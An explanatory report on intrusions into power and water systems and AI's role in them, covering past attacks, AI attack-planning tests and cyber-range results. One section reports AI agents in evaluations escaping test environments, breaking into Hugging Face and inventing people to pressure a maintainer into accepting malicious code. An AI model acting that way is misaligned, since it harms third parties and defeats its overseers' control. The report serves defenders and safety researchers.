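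The Ohio case is the strongest evidence that grid operators need data from outside their own territory. After FirstEnergy's alarms failed, its computers kept sending accurate readings to MISO and AEP, so people there had information that FirstEnergy's own operators had missed. MISO's monitoring failed because nobody had set up automatic updates for two lines, which left it with too little data. A utility that cut all its links would leave its neighbours with too little data as well, and would have too little itself if they did the same.

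These links don't have to use the internet. In 2003, control centres often exchanged readings over private networks, including one that NERC ran. During an attack, a utility could keep such a network running while cutting its office and vendor connections. Or it could send readings out through a data diode, but it would then need a separate route to receive its neighbours' data. Telephones also help, provided the person answering believes the warning. AEP got its first warning from equipment at its own end of the line and passed it to FirstEnergy by phone.

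The task force's security group also warned that links between SCADA and other networks had created vulnerabilities, and it found that some companies controlled access loosely. It found no evidence that an attacker or a computer virus had contributed to the blackout.

In Spain and Portugal, communications mattered most after the collapse. Voice systems failed at some generators and local distribution companies, which slowed the restoration, while the transmission operators' own systems kept working. The panel wants grid operators and key generators to have at least 24 hours of voice and data links that don't depend on public telecommunications. An isolated utility would need these links too. But the panel also wants operators to monitor small solar installations in real time, which would mean collecting data from many more devices outside the utility's control.

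## Intrusions into power and water systems

Intruders have deliberately disrupted power and water systems, but no known attack has come close to the scale of the blackouts that began in Ohio and Spain. In the largest attack described here, about 225,000 customers lost electricity for a few hours. The damage depended mainly on how the equipment was connected, and recovery depended on whether staff could run it without the connection.

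### Maroochy Shire, 2000

In early 2000, sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire, on the coast of Queensland, Australia, began to malfunction. Some didn't start when they should have, and alarms failed to reach the central computer. The radio control system was new, so engineers at first looked for faults in it. One of them eventually concluded that a person was sending the commands that caused the problems.

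The attacker, Vitek Boden, had worked for the contractor that installed the system and had failed to get a job with the council. He drove around the district with a computer and a radio and sent commands to the pumping stations at least 46 times. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel.

The trouble lasted from February to late April, far longer than the outages in the later cases, partly because people mistook the attack for a breakdown. It stopped when police pulled over Boden's car and found the equipment. A court sentenced him to two years in prison in 2001.

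Taking the pumps off the internet would not have stopped Boden, because he reached them by radio and already knew how the system worked. The stations could not reliably distinguish his commands from the council's.

### Ukraine, 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, operators at a power company in western Ukraine saw a cursor move across one of their screens by itself and open circuit breakers. They tried to take back control, but the intruder had locked them out. Two other regional distribution companies came under attack at almost the same time. About 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours.

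The intruders had been inside the companies' networks for months. They got into the office networks when staff opened infected email attachments, then collected passwords and learned how the companies worked. The companies had separated their office and control networks, but employees could log in remotely from one to the other with only a password, and the intruders used the same route.

The attackers needed no special knowledge of how to damage a breaker, because they could use the companies' own control software. They then made recovery harder by wiping computers and disabling the devices that passed commands from the control rooms to many substations, so operators could not have closed the breakers there remotely even with working screens.

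So the companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. This worked because the breakers were undamaged and the companies still had people who knew how to operate them on site. Power was back the same evening, within six hours. Remote control took much longer to restore. More than two months later, the control centres were still not fully working and staff were still operating some equipment manually.

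Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for the 2015 outage within days. In October 2020, the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers, from a unit that researchers call Sandworm, over this and other attacks. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) describes the outage as the start of a series of Russian attacks on Ukraine's grids. A second attack, in December 2016, cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour.

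A utility could have blocked the route into the control network by removing the remote login, or made that route harder to use by requiring a second proof of identity. Either step would have been much easier than keeping every infected email out of the office.

### Aliquippa, 2023, and Muleshoe, 2024

In November 2023, a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, stopped working normally and displayed an anti-Israel message. An alarm alerted the staff, who switched the station to manual operation, and customers did not lose water. The controller's maker, Unitronics, is Israeli, and Israel had just gone to war in Gaza. *The Philadelphia Inquirer*'s "U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities" (2026) reports that a group called CyberAv3ngers claimed the attack and targeted Unitronics devices in the United States, Britain, Israel and Ireland.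 US agencies soon attributed the campaign to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

The intruders had found a controller that was reachable from the internet and still had its factory password. They chose it because of its manufacturer and probably had no particular interest in Aliquippa. In rural County Mayo, Ireland, an attack on the same kind of device left homes without water for two days because staff could not restart the pumps as quickly as staff in Aliquippa could.

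In January 2024, somebody used a remote login to reach the water controls of Muleshoe, a Texas town of about 5,000 people, and made a storage tank overflow for roughly 30 to 45 minutes. Staff took the system offline and ran it by hand, and service continued. CBS News described attempts on several Texas utilities that season by a Russian-linked "hacktivist", or politically motivated hacker. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that Hale Center, a neighbouring town, had unplugged its system after noticing tens of thousands of login attempts in four days.

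A group calling itself the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn posted a video of the Muleshoe intrusion. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, linked the group to Sandworm in April 2024, though it could not say whether Sandworm had ordered this attack. A tank overflow does little harm beyond wasting water, but the intruder controlled a pump and may not have understood what it was connected to.

### Poland, December 2025

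On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, intruders attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a power station that also heats the homes of almost half a million people, but nobody lost electricity or heat.

At the wind and solar farms, the intruders damaged the devices that connect each site to the grid operator. The operator could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the sites kept generating power because their turbines and inverters run without outside instructions. Restoring the connection meant repairing or replacing the damaged devices. At the heating plant, the intruders stole information for months, then tried to erase the plant's computers, but security software blocked the attempt.

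CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, found that the intruders had entered the sites through internet-facing security gateways that did not require a second proof of identity. This complicates the usual advice to put controllers behind a gateway.

CERT Polska also judged that the intruders had enough access to interrupt generation at the farms, though losing all of them would not have destabilised the national grid. It tied the attack to a group that Western governments associate with Russia's domestic security service, the FSB. ESET, a Slovak security company, instead attributed it with medium confidence to Sandworm, which is part of Russian military intelligence.

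### Minnesota, July 2026

On Sunday 26 and Monday 27 July 2026, five months into the war between the United States and Iran, intruders reached the control equipment of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) reports that the state's technology agency, Minnesota IT Services, called the attacks coordinated because their timing, means of access and targets were similar. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that the agency counted a system as affected once investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not the water supply suffered, so most of the towns may have noticed little.

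Braham, a town of about 1,700 people north of Minneapolis, suffered the clearest disruption. The attack shut down the operating controls, which stopped both the well and the treatment plant. CBS News' *Cyberattack briefly shuts down Braham water plant* reports that the city posted a notice of the outage at 9:34 a.m. and another just under two hours later saying the plant was running again. The mayor said staff took about 90 minutes to isolate the affected system, restore a backup and restart. McLaughlin also mentions that workers took manual control of the pump, possibly while restoring the rest of the system.

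The water tower supplied residents in the meantime, and the city asked them to use less water. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* reports that the tower usually holds a two-day supply.

The Braham outage almost certainly happened on 27 July. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* puts it on 13 July, two weeks before the other attacks. But International Business Times UK's *Minnesota Water Systems Targeted in 'Coordinated Cyberattack'* dates the same notices about the outage to 27 July, and Stengle and Tucker also place the outage on the Monday of the wider attack. Both dates were Mondays, so WaterWorld may have counted back to the wrong one.

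In Plymouth, a suburb of about 80,000 people, the attack hit controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage lift stations, which pump wastewater uphill. These controllers track levels and pressure, run pumps and report alarms over a mobile network. Staff disconnected them from the network and ran the sites manually until communications returned on Tuesday afternoon. Water levels and quality did not change. South St. Paul and Maple Plain also lost some automated controls and used their contingency procedures. Maple Plain declared a local emergency to support its response.

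Braham officials had heard that at least four other communities suffered "the same result". This probably means they lost automatic controls, since the three other cities that described their experience all kept their water running.

Federal investigators found controllers connected directly to the internet, often through a mobile modem and with a weak password or none, so the intruders needed no AI to get in. Once in, they locked the operators out. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice from the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency, adds that the harm depended on what each controller did and on whether staff could switch to manual control. A utility that lost a monitoring device had to send someone to look at the tank, while losing a device that ran a pump might stop the pump.

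At least one utility also found that somebody had altered the programs in its controllers at several sites. This matters more than a lockout, which staff notice at once, because an altered program may keep running and do the wrong thing later. The FBI and EPA therefore advise utilities to check a backup for tampering before restoring it.

### From seven states to twelve

By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI, with effects including lost pressure and flooding. Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026) reported incidents at nine systems in Michigan, all still operating safely. A week later, CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* put the number of states at 12 or more, citing unnamed sources.

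SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA observed malicious activity against more than 100 exposed water and wastewater systems in at least 12 states during July. Press coverage captured only part of this. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) drew on press reports and analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The state totals from that work, as listed in Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026), add up to 55 attacks in nine states, 36 of them in Minnesota.

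Only one of the 55 rated as high as "medium" in severity. In that one, intruders in Georgia locked out the operators of a pump station and shut it down, so the pressure fell and groundwater could have entered the pipes. This appears to be the night-time failure in Clayton County, near Atlanta, after which officials issued a short-lived boil-water notice.

CISA said that none of the July attacks caused significant disruption. That is fair for most customers, but an earlier CISA alert mentioned boil-water notices and utilities that had to operate manually for some time. That would be a serious burden for a utility with only a few staff, even if its customers never lost water.

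It is unclear why Minnesota had so many. Small Wars Journal suspects the attackers chose the state for political reasons, since it was prominent in that year's elections and President Trump often attacked its government. The FBI and EPA offer a simpler possible explanation. Several victims had similar network set-ups provided by outside companies, so an intruder who got into one system could get into others the same way. If one installer had served many Minnesota towns, the cluster would need no political explanation, but nobody has publicly shown that one did.

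One wastewater operator, Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association, had avoided the problem by never connecting. He told McLaughlin that keeping remote technology updated and secure would take too much money, time and expertise.

### The evidence against Iran

US intelligence agencies judged within days that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks but had not reached a definitive conclusion. The FBI did not name a culprit. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026), Trump blamed Minnesota's "grossly incompetent" officials, while Governor Tim Walz blamed Iran.

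The circumstantial case for Iranian involvement is fairly strong. EPA (2026) and other agencies had warned in April that Iranian-affiliated intruders were disrupting water controls, and they expanded the warning on 22 July, four days before the attacks. TechRadar describes a leaked memo in which a state intelligence centre tied the intrusions to Iranian-affiliated hackers. The choice of controllers also resembles that in the Aliquippa attack. But anyone could have exploited the same weaknesses, and Minnesota's investigators had not established that a single group carried out all the attacks.

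McLaughlin wrote on 12 August that no Iranian group had taken credit. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* reports that CyberAv3ngers claimed responsibility. Both can be true if the claim came later. The claim is weak evidence because the group gains from exaggerating its reach, as CSIS points out about Iranian hackers in general.

The position had hardly changed by November. Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems* reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said in written testimony that Iranian state hackers and their sympathisers had targeted American infrastructure, including water and energy, since the war began. His accusation concerns the campaign as a whole and is not a formal finding on Minnesota.

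### Volt Typhoon and access kept for later

Some intruders break into a system in peacetime and do nothing visible, keeping their access for use in a crisis. This is called pre-positioning. The best-known example is a group that Microsoft named Volt Typhoon. The US government says the group works for the Chinese state, which China denies.

In February 2024, US agencies and their allies reported that the hacking group Volt Typhoon had entered the office networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had stayed in some of them for at least five years. The group typically got in through poorly maintained network equipment, then used stolen employee logins and the administrative tools already on the computers, which left few malicious programs for security software to detect. Because the targets had little value for ordinary spying, the agencies concluded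 that the group wanted to be able to disrupt operational technology during a conflict.

In November 2023, the FBI alerted the electricity and water department of Littleton, Massachusetts, to an intrusion. The security company Dragos later found that the intruders had been in the department's network for more than 300 days and had taken information about operating procedures and the layout of the grid. No customer lost power or water, so an ordinary record of outages would not include the intrusion.

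Disconnection helps most against this kind of intruder if the utility cuts the links between its office and control networks before the intruder crosses them. The intruder then can't use the stolen office logins to reach the control system. If the intruder has already left a program there, cutting the links stops new commands, but a program with a timer would still run. Staff would have to search the system before they could trust it, even disconnected.

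### Counting exposed controllers

Companies such as Censys scan the internet for exposed equipment. They send a short query to public internet addresses, often in a protocol that industrial devices use, and record any responses. Many controllers return their make and model.

In April 2026, after the first federal warning about Iran, Censys counted about 5,200 devices worldwide that identified themselves as Rockwell Automation products, the brand at the centre of the July attacks. About 3,900 were in the United States. In 2024, Censys found more than 145,000 exposed services worldwide across many brands and types of industrial equipment, roughly a third of them in the United States. The two totals measure different things, so the lower 2026 figure doesn't show a decline.

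Neither figure gives the number of water or power systems at risk. A device on a mobile modem appears under the phone company's address, so it is hard to tell from the scan whether it runs a town's well or a bakery's oven. Some devices that reply are decoys that researchers set up to attract intruders. Others change address and may be counted twice. A scan also misses equipment that is briefly offline or replies only to known computers. Some of the devices that can be reached have good passwords, so they aren't open to everyone who finds them.

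CISA's figure of more than 100 systems counts those where the agency saw an attack in one month, so it may leave out utilities that never noticed an intruder or never reported one. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that only about 420 of some 151,000 American water plants take part in the information-sharing centre WaterISAC.

Utilities may not know about their own exposure. CISA warned that even well-run utilities should check for exposed modems, because vendors and installers had fitted some of them. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, adds that many of the affected devices had no firewall or gateway in front of them. Exposure can fall quickly once somebody tells the owners. In October 2024, Censys found almost 400 control screens of American water facilities open to the web. It then worked with the EPA and the software's maker, and by the following May fewer than 6 per cent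 were still exposed.

### Why a wartime attack could be worse

Most of these intruders got in through an exposed device or a poorly protected login, and most of the physical effects ended within hours.

| Case | Way in | Physical effect | Would removing internet access have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy Shire, 2000 | Radio, by a former contractor | Sewage spills over more than two months | No |
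| Ukraine, 2015 | Infected email, then stolen passwords | Power cuts of one to six hours | Yes, if it included the path through the office network |
| Aliquippa, 2023 | Exposed controller | A pumping station switched to manual | Yes |
| Muleshoe, 2024 | Exposed remote login | A tank overflow of under an hour | Yes |
| Poland, 2025 | Exposed security gateways | Lost contact with wind and solar farms | Yes, but the sites would have needed another link to the grid operator |
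| Minnesota, 2026 | Exposed controllers | One plant offline for under two hours | Yes |

CSIS views the July attacks as opportunistic, meant mostly to frighten people by disrupting weak targets quickly and cheaply. It says manual overrides and stored water prevented worse disruption. According to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), Mullin similarly described past Iranian attacks as localised and minor in his testimony, but warned that poorly secured systems could still suffer devastating consequences.

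A determined state may be able to do more than the record shows, because known attacks are weighted towards groups with less to lose. Intruders who want publicity attack whatever is easy and announce it, while those preparing for a war have good reason to stay quiet, since using their access would reveal it and the victim would then close it.

The recoveries were also quick partly because help was available. Braham had a usable backup, a full tower and state experts to call. Plymouth had enough people to look after 16 sites by hand. If thousands of utilities were attacked in one week, they would compete for the same contractors and spare controllers. Towers like Braham's would start to run dry after two days. If the intruders also cut the power, the pumps would need generators and fuel.

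The July warning from US agencies described a more dangerous technique than a lockout. In some earlier intrusions, attackers had disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state while the operator's screen looked normal. Braham's staff knew within hours that something was wrong, but if attackers used this technique on chemical dosing, customers might find out before the operators did.

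Some evidence from wars supports the other side. The July attacks took place during a war and did little lasting damage. Russia has had strong reasons to black out Ukraine by any means since its full-scale invasion in 2022, and it has done so mainly with missiles and drones, with hacking in a supporting role. Mandiant found that Sandworm caused a power cut in October 2022 that coincided with a wave of missile strikes. A utility facing both at once would have to send crews to close breakers by hand while the substations were targets.

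## AI break-ins: test results and reported cases

The intruders who reached Minnesota's water controllers in July 2026 got in through exposed equipment with weak passwords or none, which doesn't require AI. AI would add to the danger if it helped people break into better-protected systems, attack many more systems or do more damage once inside. Laboratory tests suggest that AI can already do some of these things. But nobody has publicly shown that AI contributed to physical damage at a power or water utility in any case reported so far.

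### Planning an attack from supplied facts

In 2026 Frenos, a company that sells security for industrial systems, tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks on them. The researchers told each model about a target, its starting access, the available actions and the goal. The model had to put the actions in an order that would reach the goal, and the researchers then checked in a simulation whether the plan would have worked. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports 16,980 tests: 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs.

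Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, writes that three of the ten models succeeded in roughly 90 per cent of attempts, while three others, all frontier models (the most advanced ones), succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. According to Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, Frenos tested six frontier models, whose results fell into two groups far apart, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

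| Models | Share of planning attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three strongest frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos also measured coverage, its term for the share of attack routes a model solved at least once. Consistency is the share of attempts that succeed. A model that tries ten routes five times each and solves every route exactly once has 100 per cent coverage but only 20 per cent consistency. An intruder who can test plans safely beforehand cares mostly about coverage, but one who gets a single try on a live system needs consistency.

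Carrying out a successful attack is much harder than writing a good plan for one. The researchers gave the models their targets and options, so the study did not test whether the models could find either in the real world. Some plans left out necessary steps or relied on access the intruder would not have had. An experienced person could correct such mistakes, but an agent acting alone might not notice them until the attack failed. Frenos also has a commercial interest in alarming results, and because it did not name the models, others would struggle to check its figures.

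In one respect, however, the study may understate what AI can do. Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the team used a fairly simple harness, the software that connects a model to tools and keeps it on task. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton found that a harness can matter more than the choice of model, so a low score for a model on its own is not very reassuring. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 models in the firm's ranking on breaking into a network, with a score of 13. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that a purpose-built harness brought Sonnet 5 close to Anthropic's Mythos, which had scored 67 points more.

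### From a simulated plant to a hardened company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has models carry out attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", is a company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The attack takes seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

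In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the company range, in 3 of 10 attempts, but it could not finish Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* says this did not necessarily show a weakness with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck earlier, on ordinary office computers. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed in the same part of Cooling Tower.

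AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the company range in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts at each, these success rates are rough. For Cooling Tower, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 per cent. Both ranges are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to the network. The results show that AI can sometimes complete an attack on a simple, unguarded industrial network, and some small utilities are not much better protected.

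AISI published a result from a much harder range on 1 December 2026. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates a fictional research company, not a power company or an industrial plant. It has strong security settings and, unlike the earlier ranges, no planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in all their completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

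The earlier models had got stuck on office computers, and intruders also went through office networks to reach Ukraine's control rooms in 2015. If AI can now get through a well-protected office network, utilities depend more on the barrier between that network and the control system.

The test was still easier for the models than attacking a real company would be. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Automatic protection ran on the computers, but no staff watched for intruders or responded to them, and one set of Windows defences was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK NCSC called the result a significant step up, but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

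These results go out of date quickly. In June 2026, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, concluded that AI systems were far from reliable at complete attacks. Their results varied a lot between runs, and they struggled with long chains of steps. Six months later, two models were solving a hardened network every time. The ranges differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but AISI has measured the trend on a fixed set of tasks. It rates each security task by how long an expert would need to complete it. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task a model could complete 80 per cent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months, or increasing nearly sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, though AISI could not tell whether they were the start of a faster one.

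### Real controllers in a laboratory

Booz Allen, which sells security services, has also tested AI on physical equipment. In October 2026 it published preliminary findings from an isolated laboratory in Virginia, built to resemble a factory. The laboratory had hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real PLCs, a SCADA system, a motor drive and a robotic arm, on a network divided into zones. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models met all eight goals the researchers set, and in the last test took control of the arm and moved it.

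The researchers gave the models the boundaries of the network and general directions, but no engineering documents. They also required a person's approval before the models exploited a weakness or did anything with a physical effect, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). The test therefore shows what a person could do with AI's help, which is easier to achieve than an attack without human involvement. Meeting eight chosen goals also does not establish a success rate.

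In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The models mostly used default passwords and the equipment's own commands, as a skilled engineer might. Their advantage was speed, as one run did both the research and the troubleshooting that had previously taken several specialists days.

The tests also showed that one SCADA gateway in the laboratory's control system was already logged in to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had found. Anyone who controlled the gateway could have sent commands to those PLCs while showing the operators false readings. Many utilities have a similar central server, and they should limit which devices it can command and give operators a second way to check what the equipment is doing.

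Firewalls, segmentation and security software slowed the models or blocked particular actions, though the models often found another way. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local-control setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. Such a setting costs little and protects a pump from remote commands, whether they come from a person or an AI system.

### A water utility in Monterrey

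The clearest real case of AI-assisted intrusion at a utility comes from Mexico, where an unidentified intruder broke into nine government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. In January, the intruder seriously compromised the office network of the water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area, then tried to get from there into its operational technology (OT).

There is good evidence that the intruder used AI. In late February, the security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the intruder's materials, and Dragos examined the part about the water utility, according to Process Online's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026). Smart Water Magazine reports that Dragos called Anthropic's Claude the "primary technical executor" of the operation, and that OpenAI's GPT models did analytical work.

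WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Claude identified a system close to the operational technology (OT) as a potentially critical target without the intruder pointing it out, and looked for a way through it. Claude also helped to produce a 17,000-line program for use inside the office network. The attempt on the OT failed, Dragos found no sign that the intruder had compromised any operational systems, and there was no physical effect.

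Dragos found no new technique for attacking industrial equipment. It was concerned about how quickly the intruder could build and improve tools, and how AI might shorten the time between a break-in to the office network and an attempt on the plant. The head of another security company, Red Sift, told WaterWorld that AI was lowering the barrier to entry "almost to zero". The Monterrey evidence does not establish that, because nobody knows who the intruder was or how much skill they had, and the intruder did not get from the office network into the OT.

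### Siemens controllers and a British power plant

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that intruders were using AI-generated programs against Siemens S7 controllers, a common type of PLC. According to the agencies' *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the programs were disguised as ordinary monitoring tools and could read and change data in the controllers. The main targets included the energy, water, chemical and food sectors.

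The agencies state as fact that AI produced the programs, but they do not explain how they know. They may have evidence they cannot publish, but AI-written code can look much like a person's, so outsiders have to take the attribution on trust. The agencies do not name a culprit. They think the intruders were probably studying targets and developing tools to prepare for later disruption. They report no stopped pumps or lost supply.

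Some press coverage went further than the advisory, which describes people using AI to write and improve their tools. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* describes AI systems that could link several exploits together to take control of PLCs. The advisory recommends familiar precautions, such as listing every controller, installing security updates, setting passwords and keeping the controllers off the internet.

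Three days after the advisory, The Telegraph reported that Iranian-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant, which shut down for four days. The newspaper said the shutdown did not affect Britain's wider power supply, according to *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026). Key facts were still unknown at the time, including which devices the intruders had reached. A specialist at the security company Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same group was behind the British and American attacks.

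There is no public evidence that the intruders in the British case used AI, although the case appears in an article about AI. Help Net Security, which describes the site as a gas-turbine plant, wrote in October that nobody had publicly attributed the shutdown to AI. The British case is the only one of the three that had a physical effect, and the best evidence of AI use comes from one of the other two.

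| Case | Evidence that intruders used AI | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | Strong: investigators recovered the intruder's materials | None found |
| Siemens controllers in the US, August 2026 | Stated by five agencies without an explanation | None reported |
| British power plant, reported August 2026 | None made public | A four-day shutdown, with no effect on wider supply |

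### Break-ins that nobody ordered

During 2026, AI agents also attacked real organisations while their developers or testers were measuring their abilities. Nobody had chosen these organisations as targets. The agents were trying to solve a security challenge, and some of their attempts went outside the test.

OpenAI disclosed the first reported case on 21 July. According to ORF Middle East, two of its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during an internal test. CPO Magazine reports that the models first hacked their way out of OpenAI's internal systems to reach the internet.

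A week later, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge by seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but admits that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier. OpenAI gives a similar account of its own model's actions. In one case, the model placed harmful data on a publicly reachable server. The set-up did not work, and OpenAI found no evidence that any real system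 had contacted it.

AISI had helped to create the conditions for this by deliberately giving the agents internet access and turning off the filters that normally block misuse. In some runs, the prompt wrongly implied that the challenge had no solution within the rules, but some agents went outside the test even with correct instructions. AISI is unsure how far the agents understood that the targets were real when they acted.

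Anthropic has also reported incidents from its own testing. CPO Magazine compares them with the Hugging Face break-in and the AISI case, and notes that the agents were always pursuing the testing goal they had been given. It considers the AISI case new because a model decided independently to use deception. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

None of the organisations named in these incidents runs a power or water system, but one could still have been affected, since AISI also notified parties that it did not name. The incidents matter to utilities because an agent looking for a way to finish its task may try any equipment that responds. Unlike a software maintainer, who can refuse a suspicious change, a PLC without a password will accept the agent's command.

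Developers are trying to prevent this through training as well as network limits. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes a security model that the company trained to stay within the scope researchers set. AISI is adding tighter network controls and live monitoring to its tests. These measures would still help if the training failed, and a utility that lets an AI agent onto its office network could use both.

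### What speed and scale change

Most specialists agree that AI has not yet given intruders new ways to attack industrial equipment. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official, says in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) that AI increases the volume and pace of "run-of-the-mill attacks", and that most attacks on operational technology (OT) require nothing particularly novel. If AI mainly makes familiar attacks faster and more frequent, utilities that remove exposed equipment, change factory passwords and divide their networks have already dealt with much of the risk.

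The other reading is that a large enough gain in speed changes the risk even if every technique stays the same. Suppose an intruder has 300 hours to spend and needs 100 hours to understand each unfamiliar water system. That allows three attempts. If AI cuts the preparation to one hour, the same intruder can make 300. With a 2 per cent chance of success each time, the expected number of successful break-ins rises from 0.06 to 6, though no single attempt is more likely to succeed. These numbers are only an illustration, but a finding of "no new techniques" does not rule out this kind of increase in risk.

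Lower costs also make more targets worth attacking. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint told Alspach that there may be only 12 of a given industrial system in the world. Studying one used to take more effort than it was worth to most intruders, who could not reuse the work elsewhere. Wieczorek puts the cost now at "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". He was speaking figuratively, but obscurity protects a control system less than it once did. AI also helps defenders, who can use it to write protections for equipment too rare to interest a security vendor.

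In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months in 2025. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek got less far. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot monitor or withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. AISI cautions that the measured gap does not predict when open models will match the larger jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

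Intruders need more than access to cause physical damage, and Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that they mostly lack knowledge of the machinery. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder who understood refrigeration set valves in a way that destroyed the compressors, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. The makers of ZionSiphon, a malicious program aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, never finished the part meant to cause harm, and a mistake in the code made the program delete itself before reaching that part.

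The most important open question in the dispute is whether AI can supply this knowledge. CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, written before today's language models, expected machine learning models of an industrial process to help skilled attackers but not weak ones. Samuel Linares of Accenture takes nearly the opposite view, telling Alspach that AI can guide someone who knows nothing about OT into doing very dangerous things. Help Net Security sees Monterrey as the start of this change. The case only weakly supports that reading, because Claude identified an important computer but never reached the point of having to predict what a command would do to the water. The Booz Allen tests are stronger evidence, since a model worked out the robotic arm's limits and moved it. But moving an arm in a laboratory is still much simpler than upsetting a treatment process while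 its alarms and chemical tests are working.

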